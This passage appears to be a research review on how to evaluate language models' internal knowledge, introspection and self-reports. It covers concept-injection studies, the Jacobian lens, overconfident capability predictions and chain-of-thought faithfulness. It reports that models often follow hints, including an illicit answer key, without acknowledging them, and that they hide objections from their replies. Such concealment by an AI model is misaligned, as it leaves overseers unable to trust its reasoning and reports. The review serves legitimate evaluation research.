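Post-training made the authorship judgments worse. Sensitivity fell by 0.34 on average (uncertainty range 0.11 to 0.56). It fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two. The result depended a lot on the wording of the prompt. Laubrock tried three wordings, and sensitivity fell under all three in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text collection.

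In this test, the models had to say whether each statement was true. Their judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", mostly changed in the opposite direction. The test could measure a d' no higher than 4.54.

| Model | Authorship: average change in d' | Negated statements: base model's d' | Negated statements: d' after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
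| Gemma 3 12B | −0.44 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.45 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.10 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.06 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The two Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" less than a third of their probability between them, so their figures are less certain.)

Probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, even in the base models that answered badly. Laubrock concludes that these base models had already combined the fact with the negation and failed only to use the result. But every statement in this set contained "not", so a probe could have detected whether the city and the country belong together and learned from its labels to reverse the answer. Another test supports this explanation. When Laubrock trained a probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones,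 it got them backwards in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus (d' of −1.28 and −1.43). After the first stage of post-training, it got them the right way round (0.69 and 3.05). These base models had the geographical facts but may not have applied the negation to them.

To find out where the changes took effect, Laubrock ran two versions of a model on the same prompt and copied internal states from one into the other. Apertus had a d' of 0.43 on the textbook summaries as a base model and −0.04 after the first stage of post-training. Halfway through its 32 layers, copying the states for the text made almost no difference. Copying the base model's states for the question and the cue to answer, which came after the text, raised the post-trained version's d' to 0.41. By that layer, the drop came from how the model used the text when processing the later words of the prompt.

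In other cases, the model's internal states for the text itself mattered more. They accounted for part of the decline in earlier layers of Apertus. In OLMo 2, the states for the negated statement alone accounted for up to 82% of the improvement, with the peak at layer 12. Post-training can therefore change both what a model encodes about a text and how it uses that information to answer.

It also changed how the models used a hint about the right answer. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If a model's evidence about each text stays the same, the logarithm of its odds for "AI" should differ between the two prompts by

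ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, far more than the hint justified. This mainly moved the criterion and changed sensitivity much less.

### Training that brings out an ability in one place and reverses it in another

A search of the data used to post-train OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge who had written a text. That fits the different effects on the two tasks but doesn't establish their cause. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts labeled by whether a person or an AI had written them. Other copies were fine-tuned on the same texts with random labels.

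| Texts judged | d' after correct labels | d' after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on the correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. On individual chat messages, its answers closely followed the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model. The model had learned to rely on signs of AI-written news that were misleading in chat messages. Evaluators who fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden ability should therefore test it on more than one type of material, since testing this model only on chat messages would have suggested that the training had failed, and testing it only on news would have suggested a general ability that it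 lacked.

These experiments used fairly small models, and fine-tuning only on ordinary conversations did not reproduce the decline that the official post-training caused. The labels show that training can set the direction of a judgment, but they don't show which part of OLMo 2's real training data did so.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

Laubrock needed a labelled set of texts for each property. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something more general: the part of a model's internal state that it is ready to put into words. Their Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studies the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

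Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. Instead of skipping the remaining layers, it estimates what they usually do to an intermediate state. For each layer, the researchers calculate how much every number in the final state would change if each number in the intermediate state changed slightly. This table of rates is called a Jacobian matrix. They average it over many positions in 1,000 varied texts:

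J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t' is the state after the last layer at position t', which is either t or a later position. To read a new state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's final step, which ranks the words that the state tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

The average matters because a state can have effects specific to one prompt. In the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state that represents a spider makes "8" more likely, but in most other texts it would make "spider" more likely and have no particular effect on "8". Averaging over many texts keeps the link to "spider". Using the lens, the researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider"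 with the one for "ant", the model answered "6" instead of "8". Such swaps redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the internal state that a small number of these word patterns can make up. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's states. About 25 patterns are active at a time, but many of them correspond to aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at once.

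The researchers chose the patterns for their effect on the model's words, so changing them predictably changes its output. To test whether the rest of the internal state could also change the output, they prompted the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of its variation, and the part outside. Replacing the part inside with that of another item put the new item among the model's five most probable answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the part outside with equal strength. Even this small effect disappeared when they prevented the new item from entering the J-space in later layers.

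### Writing Spanish while reporting French

A model can use a piece of information for several purposes, only some of which may depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and asked it to do four kinds of task. They swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in the model's states for the words of the question.

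| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's report and its inferences almost every time, but had little effect on the other two tasks. The lens detected the name of the language equally often in all four tasks. Reading internal states alone would therefore have shown that the information was present in every task, but not that only two depended on it.

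The swap left the states for the passage itself unchanged, so the model could have kept writing Spanish by relying directly on the Spanish words. A second experiment largely avoids this problem because the researchers changed the states at every position. They used passages with lines of roughly equal length. To know where to break the next line, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line has.

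When Sonnet 4.5 continued one of these passages, it broke the line at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". They then replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties. The model now answered "65", but the change did not affect where it broke the line. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "S" instead of "F". The results were similar for eleven passages.

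The model therefore had the line length in a form that controlled its writing but not its answers, and could bring it into the J-space when a question required it. An evaluator who looked only at the J-space while the model was continuing the text would have missed the line length, but asking the model for it would have produced a nearly correct number.

### What suppressing the J-space spares and impairs

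To see what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten most active patterns at every position, through some or most of the middle layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to say, so as to disrupt its reasoning and not just delete its answer. The model still wrote fluently, and most of its next-word predictions in ordinary text changed little.

Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judgments of sentiment and grammar, and questions whose answer appeared word for word in a text. But it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, poems and open trivia questions also fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without suppression.

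Multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions differed in this respect, as one would expect if recognising an answer is less demanding than producing it. The two tests asked about different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The results also show that not every kind of report needs the J-space. A model that says whether a sentence is grammatical is answering a question about it, yet it could do so almost as well with its J-space suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on it.

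The model's performance on school-level mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think the written steps hold some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This is a reason for evaluators to allow written working, since a model that fails a problem when it must answer immediately may be able to calculate the intermediate results but lack room to hold them.

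### Reactions that never reach the reply

Gurnee and colleagues, like Laubrock, compared a post-trained model with its base version. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, it showed words such as "pain" and "now". Across several small sets of prompts, base models often gave similar replies, but the relevant ideas appeared more strongly in the J-space only once the reply had begun. Post-training made the assistant's reaction appear earlier, while the model was still reading the user's message.

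Some of a model's reactions stay in its internal state and don't appear in its answer. The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately after that opening, "BUT" was prominent in the lens, far more so than in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so someone who read only the reply would conclude that it had no objection. When the researchers started its reply with a factual mistake instead, the model nearly always corrected the mistake or stopped.

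The lens can suggest what a reply left out, but only in single words. A reader can't tell from a word such as "BUT" what the objection was, and may read a more definite thought into it than the model had.

### How far the comparison with a human workspace goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of how the brain makes information available for speech, reasoning and action. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing. A small selection of information enters a workspace that all these systems can use, and people can report only the information in that workspace.

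Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* because it offers a version of the theory that researchers can test in detail. They are especially impressed by the swaps, which neuroscientists can't perform on people, and by the line lengths that enter the J-space only when a question requires them. They discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and their questions prompted some of the analyses.

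Dehaene and Naccache also see clear differences between the brain and a language model. The brain keeps information active in its workspace through loops between regions, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once and returns to earlier thoughts mainly by rereading its own text. Their theory predicts brain cells that specialise in workspace activity, but the J-space shares its units with everything else. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. A later experiment found something similar in Claude. When researchers blended the names of two countries, its middle layers settled on one of them. Dehaene and Naccache say this kind of entry has still not been fully demonstrated. They add that the model lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, and they urge caution in comparing it with the human mind.

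The lens can identify only ideas that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words. It lists ideas without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. It finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the layers, either because they contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read what is there. The model may therefore still be able to report an idea that the lens doesn't show.

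### Asking so that the answer needs the information

The line-length experiment gives evaluators a reason not to infer what a model can report from what it does, or the reverse. A model may break lines correctly without representing their length in a form it could state, or it may state the right length through a process that doesn't affect where it breaks the line. Evaluators therefore need to test the two abilities separately, by scoring the line breaks and by asking the model for the length.

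The question should also require the information. A model can continue a text without putting the line length into words, and it can assess a nodule without mentioning an emergency. If it leaves something out in such a case, the easiest check is to ask about it directly in a new run, and then to ask a question whose answer depends on it. A good example is to ask for the first letter of the line length when spelled out, because a model can't answer just by repeating a number from the prompt.

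Even so, Sonnet 4.5 differed from GY because, in its normal state, it answered the questions about language and line length correctly on nearly every trial. The arrows in Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams are more like blindsight, since the model could hardly report their direction although probes could decode it. But nobody has shown that the model used the direction for anything else. To establish a closer parallel, researchers would need a task that the model can do only by using the arrows' direction, and would have to show that it still can't name that direction under any reasonable wording of the question.

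## What models say about their own abilities and internal states

GY, a patient with blindsight, denied seeing things that he could locate, so his reports understated his ability. Language models usually overstate their ability when they are asked whether they can do a task. Asking a model whether it can do a task is a separate test from having it attempt the task.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in a separate run. The researchers turned off reasoning in the models that normally reason before they answer, so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still tended to give higher estimates for tasks they could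 solve than for tasks they couldn't, so they had some sensitivity to their own ability but claimed it too readily.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. A model gained a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could decline any job. Each model could do about half the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. Even after several failures, all the models predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the jobs and began to make a profit. Its estimates were no better than before at distinguishing the jobs it could do from those it couldn't, so it had mainly become more cautious. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and roughly broke even.

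The models' estimates didn't reliably become more accurate as they worked on a task either. In a third experiment, ten models repaired real software and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found the same tendency in three newer models that work by typing commands into a computer. The models overestimated their success by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 to 41 points on a harder one. The table covers the easier set, with the predictions calculated from the reported overestimates.

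| Model | Predicted success | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 92% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 85% |

The predictions were too high as estimates of success on a single attempt, but slightly too low as estimates of at least one success in 32 attempts. If one success in 32 counts as an ability, these models did not overrate themselves on this set. But a user would have to find the attempt that worked, and the smaller models were poor at recognizing it. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts and judged 31 of them successful. On another, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

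Agents doing research also seem to misjudge their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish.

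### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general?

A model could predict its own results fairly accurately without drawing on any knowledge of itself. If it has read that language models struggle with some kinds of question, it can predict its own failures as an outsider would. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models two versions of each question, one about themselves and one about "capable AI agents in general". The questions covered nine sets of tests, including tests of what a model knows, whether it gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, and whether it lies under pressure.

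When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about AI agents in general matched their behavior at least as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35). When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost uncorrelated with what they did (0.04).

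Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so the tests of knowledge left little for a model to know about itself in particular. The comparison is more informative for two sets of tests of whether agents keep to a policy, where models differ most. Models' predictions about themselves had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with their results, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their predictions about agents in general. This advantage may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's results about as well (0.24 and 0.21). Song and colleagues found something similar for grammar, where a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model.

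The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. An evaluator who relies on self-descriptions may therefore overestimate what a model can do and underestimate how often it will misbehave.

### Putting a thought into a model

To check what a model says about its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is, and one way is to insert a concept into it themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal states of Claude models for prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for the concept of dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its states at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

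A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before its reply mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best insertion layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect a thought. The insertions also didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions.

Some of the failures resemble blindsight, in that the inserted concept affected what the model wrote although the model denied detecting anything. For example, after Lindsey inserted the pattern for "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

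Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for such denials in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. A language model stores some of the numbers it computes for earlier tokens and reuses them when processing later ones. The researchers inserted a concept while the model was processing the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording was fixed. They then stopped the insertion and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because the insertion had stopped, any remaining trace of the concept had to come from the stored numbers.

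By default, the model almost always denied it. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% with nothing inserted and 0.3% with a concept inserted. But using the logit lens, the researchers found that inserting a concept made "yes" much more probable from about layer 48 of the model's 64. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could draw on its earlier internal states and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" on trials with a real insertion rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%.

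### Did sensitivity change, or only the criterion?

The document could have made the model more willing to say "yes", better at telling the two kinds of trial apart, or both. If we treat the average probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, we get these values for d' and c.

| Prompt | "Yes" with nothing inserted | "Yes" with a concept inserted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
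| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

Both sensitivity (d') and the criterion changed. The criterion became less strict, though it remained strict. If only the criterion had changed, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have come with a hit rate of about 1.1%, far below the observed 39.9%. Because of rounding alone, the first d' could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.27, but the conclusion is the same across that range.

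Converting a 39.9% probability of "yes" into "yes" on 39.9% of trials assumes a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, the model would say "yes" on every trial where that was the most probable reply and on no others. The figure is also an average over nine concepts, so the model could have detected some nearly always and others never.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally on trials with and without an inserted concept. Without that assumption, a change of criterion alone could produce all four percentages only if the evidence varied about a fifth as much on trials with an insertion as on trials without one. That seems unlikely, since the trials with an insertion used nine different concepts.

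Finally, these values measure what someone could learn from the model's replies. If every insertion raised the probability of "yes" from exactly 0.2% to exactly 0.3%, someone who could read the probabilities would identify every insertion, but the replies would give a d' of only 0.13. The signal in the later layers suggests that much of the information was already in the model before the researchers added the document. The document may therefore have made that information available to the reply, which would register as a rise in sensitivity when only replies are measured.

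### When "yes" has nothing to do with the question

A model can have a high d' without detecting anything. If inserting a concept makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, it will say "yes" more often on trials with an insertion but not on the others. This raises d' just as detection would.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting a thought into Llama-3.1-8B raised its score for "yes" even on an unrelated question. At the setting where detection looked best, accuracy was 97.3% after they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no". But the insertion raised the score for "yes" about as much when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment (3.22) as when they asked about a thought (3.19). *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small models.

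Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran similar checks. Insertion changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points on questions with clear answers, and random noise of the same size as the concept pattern had almost no effect. But on four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, insertion changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. With the explanatory document, the probability changed by up to 39.1 points on the question about an injected thought, but under several of the other prompts it changed more on the confusing questions than on that one. Insertion may therefore make the model less certain in general, which would affect its answers most where it was not already sure of "no". The document might also have made the model less sure of its "no" to the question about an injected thought.

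The effect of the document also depended on how the researchers described the insertion. With the explanatory document, the model's average accuracy on the two kinds of trial was 84% when they wrongly told it that they had changed its parameters by fine-tuning, and 70% when they described the insertion correctly. In another version of the prompt, they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Accuracy was 68% with no document and reached 84% with meaningless Latin filler. The model could have answered that question just because a concept was unusually active, without knowing that someone had put it there.

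In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because false alarms rose to 97%. Those figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so the model said "yes" less often when there was something to detect than when there was not. Its d' was about −1.3 and its criterion was very lax. An evaluator who tested Llama only with the document would have missed the sensitivity it showed without one. In Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, each of the five documents, including one about gardening, raised accuracy from 55% to between 79% and 94%.

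### Noticing something without knowing what

A model that detects a particular thought should be able to say what the thought is. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their main model a numbered list of the nine concepts and used the logit lens to see which number it favoured at layer 62. With the explanatory document, the correct concept had an average probability of 30%, compared with 11% by chance. "Programming" and "truth" accounted for most of this. The model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that was the right answer, but it also favoured "programming" when many of the other concepts were correct, and it almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

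In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple." "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

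On trials where the models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as with nothing inserted, but fell before the output. On ordinary questions whose answer was "no", insertion lowered these odds, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

But these models sometimes reported things that weren't true. At one setting, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, after the researchers suggested they might have given it that feeling. It also sometimes agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported thoughts injected into another model as often as thoughts injected into itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their claim on the layers where it reported its own injected thoughts more often than any of these things.

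In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) examined what models detect when they answer correctly. On some trials, they injected nothing but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injected thought. The models could initially choose only between an injected thought and nothing having happened, so the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still mostly chose an injected thought, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Both results fit a general sensitivity to unusual states better than an ability to recognise tampering. Even so, a model with that sensitivity would be responding to something real, and it would understate its ability if it flatly denied detecting anything.

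The patients with type 2 blindsight also felt that something had happened without being able to say what. But researchers can't easily separate a person's feeling from their guess about its cause. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) distinguished between detecting a thought, naming it, and saying where it came from. They showed six models a picture, usually a plain grey one, and inserted a concept into the models' internal states as they answered.

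On 35% of trials, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the inserted concept without also claiming to see it. It made 3 false reports in 972 trials with nothing inserted. Qwen3-VL-8B detected an insertion on 61% of trials but gave the right word on only 3.3%. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B almost always denied that there was a thought, but when asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave the inserted concept 21% of the time.

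The insertion continued while the model wrote, so in that last result it could have pushed the word directly into the answer. That would be a simpler explanation than a comparison with a patient who sees nothing but guesses correctly. Gemma's reports were also fragile. When the picture showed an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. With a differently worded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures when nothing had been inserted. For example, it gave "temptation" as the thought for an apple.

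### Forced choice and a test that found nothing

Hahami and colleagues ran the test closest to the forced-choice tests used with patients. They showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, inserted a concept into the model's internal states for one of them, and asked which sentence it was. A general push towards "yes" can't help on this task. At the best combination of layer and strength, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In the earlier yes/no test, the same model leaned towards "no" on average, even at the setting that pushed it hardest towards "yes".

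The model could do this only when the researchers inserted the concept in the first few layers, and it did no better than chance from about layer 8 onwards. A change that early is almost a change to the text itself, so the model may have noticed an odd sentence rather than an odd internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. Three models located an inserted concept among ten positions more often than chance, but did poorly when the researchers instead replaced the token at one position with the word for the concept.

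Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign that models can report changes to their internal states. Ferrara altered those states in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, asked the models whether anything about their computation had changed, and compared the answers with those from unaltered runs. The area under the curve was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the precision comes from two models with 11,216 pairs of trials between them. The test of all eight had only 508 pairs, though its result was also at chance.

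The information was present in the two models Ferrara examined more closely. At the layer Ferrara had altered, a probe could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, and in later layers it made no errors. After training on similar changes, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs. The test could therefore register a correct report, but training may have created the ability to make one.

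Before that training, Qwen2.5-7B answered on almost every trial that nothing had changed. An answer that never varies has an area of 0.5, whatever the model has detected. The model also reported its confidence, which was lower when Ferrara had altered its states. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an area of 0.647, or a d' of about 0.5. As with the patient SL, a finer scale revealed a difference that yes/no answers had hidden. But the drop in confidence may be only a side effect of the disturbance, and the model's answers didn't connect it with any change.

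Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's, because Ferrara's changes did not represent concepts, and Claude Opus 4.1 also rarely noticed random patterns (on 9 of 100 trials, even when they were unusually strong). But Ferrara's result means researchers can't assume that a typical open model will report a change to its internal states, even if a probe detects that change perfectly.

### Where the default "no" comes from

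Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to deny having unusual abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly supports this, but also shows that post-training can create the ability to detect an inserted thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been inserted. The post-trained version made no false claims and detected some of the inserted thoughts. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, this ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

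The researchers traced the answer in Gemma to two groups of components. One group, in later layers, produces "no" by default. The other, in earlier layers, responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first. A weak disturbance therefore leaves "no" in place, much as a strict criterion would. The model relies mostly on different, later components to name the concept, which fits the finding that models can detect an insertion without identifying it.

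They then removed the pattern in Gemma's internal states that leads it to refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The rates after the removal give a d' of 1.8 and a c of 0.55. The rates before it can't be converted exactly, because a rate of zero has no position on the normal curve. But if the true false-alarm rate had been 0.1%, d' would have been about 1.9 before the removal, with a very strict c of 2.2. A change of criterion could therefore explain the whole rise in detection. Phillips would say the same of a blindsight patient who is willing to call an experience awareness but not sight.

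By contrast, adding a small learned adjustment to Gemma's internal states raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts the researchers had not used in training, without increasing false alarms. This looks more like a gain in sensitivity. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and that ordinary prompts had failed to bring it out, but the adjustment may instead have taught the model to use a signal it had not used before.

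## What a model's explanation leaves out

Evaluators can also ask a model how it reached an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. If they grade this text instead of the answer, they may miss an ability the model used but didn't describe, or credit the model with one it can only describe.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two numbers. They built a second network that imitates the model using millions of simpler components, many of which respond to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. They then identified which components led to the answer and tested some of the links by altering the original model.

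When the model adds 36 and 59, some components estimate that the total is near 92, while others work out that its last digit is 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives that answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same components as before. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that never required it to describe its method. The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it left out the estimate and included a carrying step that the trace did not show.

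The model's explanation of its method is inaccurate, but that alone isn't evidence of a hidden ability. An evaluator would have given the model full marks for either the answer or the explanation, because the school method of carrying also gives 95. The explanation is more likely to mislead someone who uses it to predict how the model will do on other sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine the middle digits of a long sum.

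Explanations can also be accurate. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Components representing preeclampsia were active before the word appeared. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested checking for decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The stated diagnosis had therefore influenced the answer. These examples can't show how often explanations are accurate, because the researchers chose them from the prompts on which the tracing method gave satisfying results, only about a quarter of those they tried.

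### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test a model's explanation without tracing the whole computation by controlling one cause of the answer. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice academic questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Even when further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

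Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as having changed the answer if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times for the five hints that added text to the prompt. Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models.

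This doesn't show that newer models are more open about hints, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its rate in Young's was 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was less strict, and the model may have been updated.

The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a second method that searched the reasoning for telltale words, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

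| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by word search and panel | Acknowledged, by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data tags give B as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission says B | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

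The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of those cases the judge did not think their reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model might note that the professor favours B and then give other reasons for choosing B. A search for the word "professor" would count that explanation as disclosing the influence, but it would still mislead a reader about why the model chose B.

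Some explanations that don't mention the hint may be accurate, because any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, even if the hint itself had no influence. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and the models switched to that option in about 3% of runs (186 of 5,976). If the same number of switches in the "earlier conversation" test had nothing to do with the hint, the models acknowledged the hint in about 50% of the cases where it did matter, rather than 35.5%.

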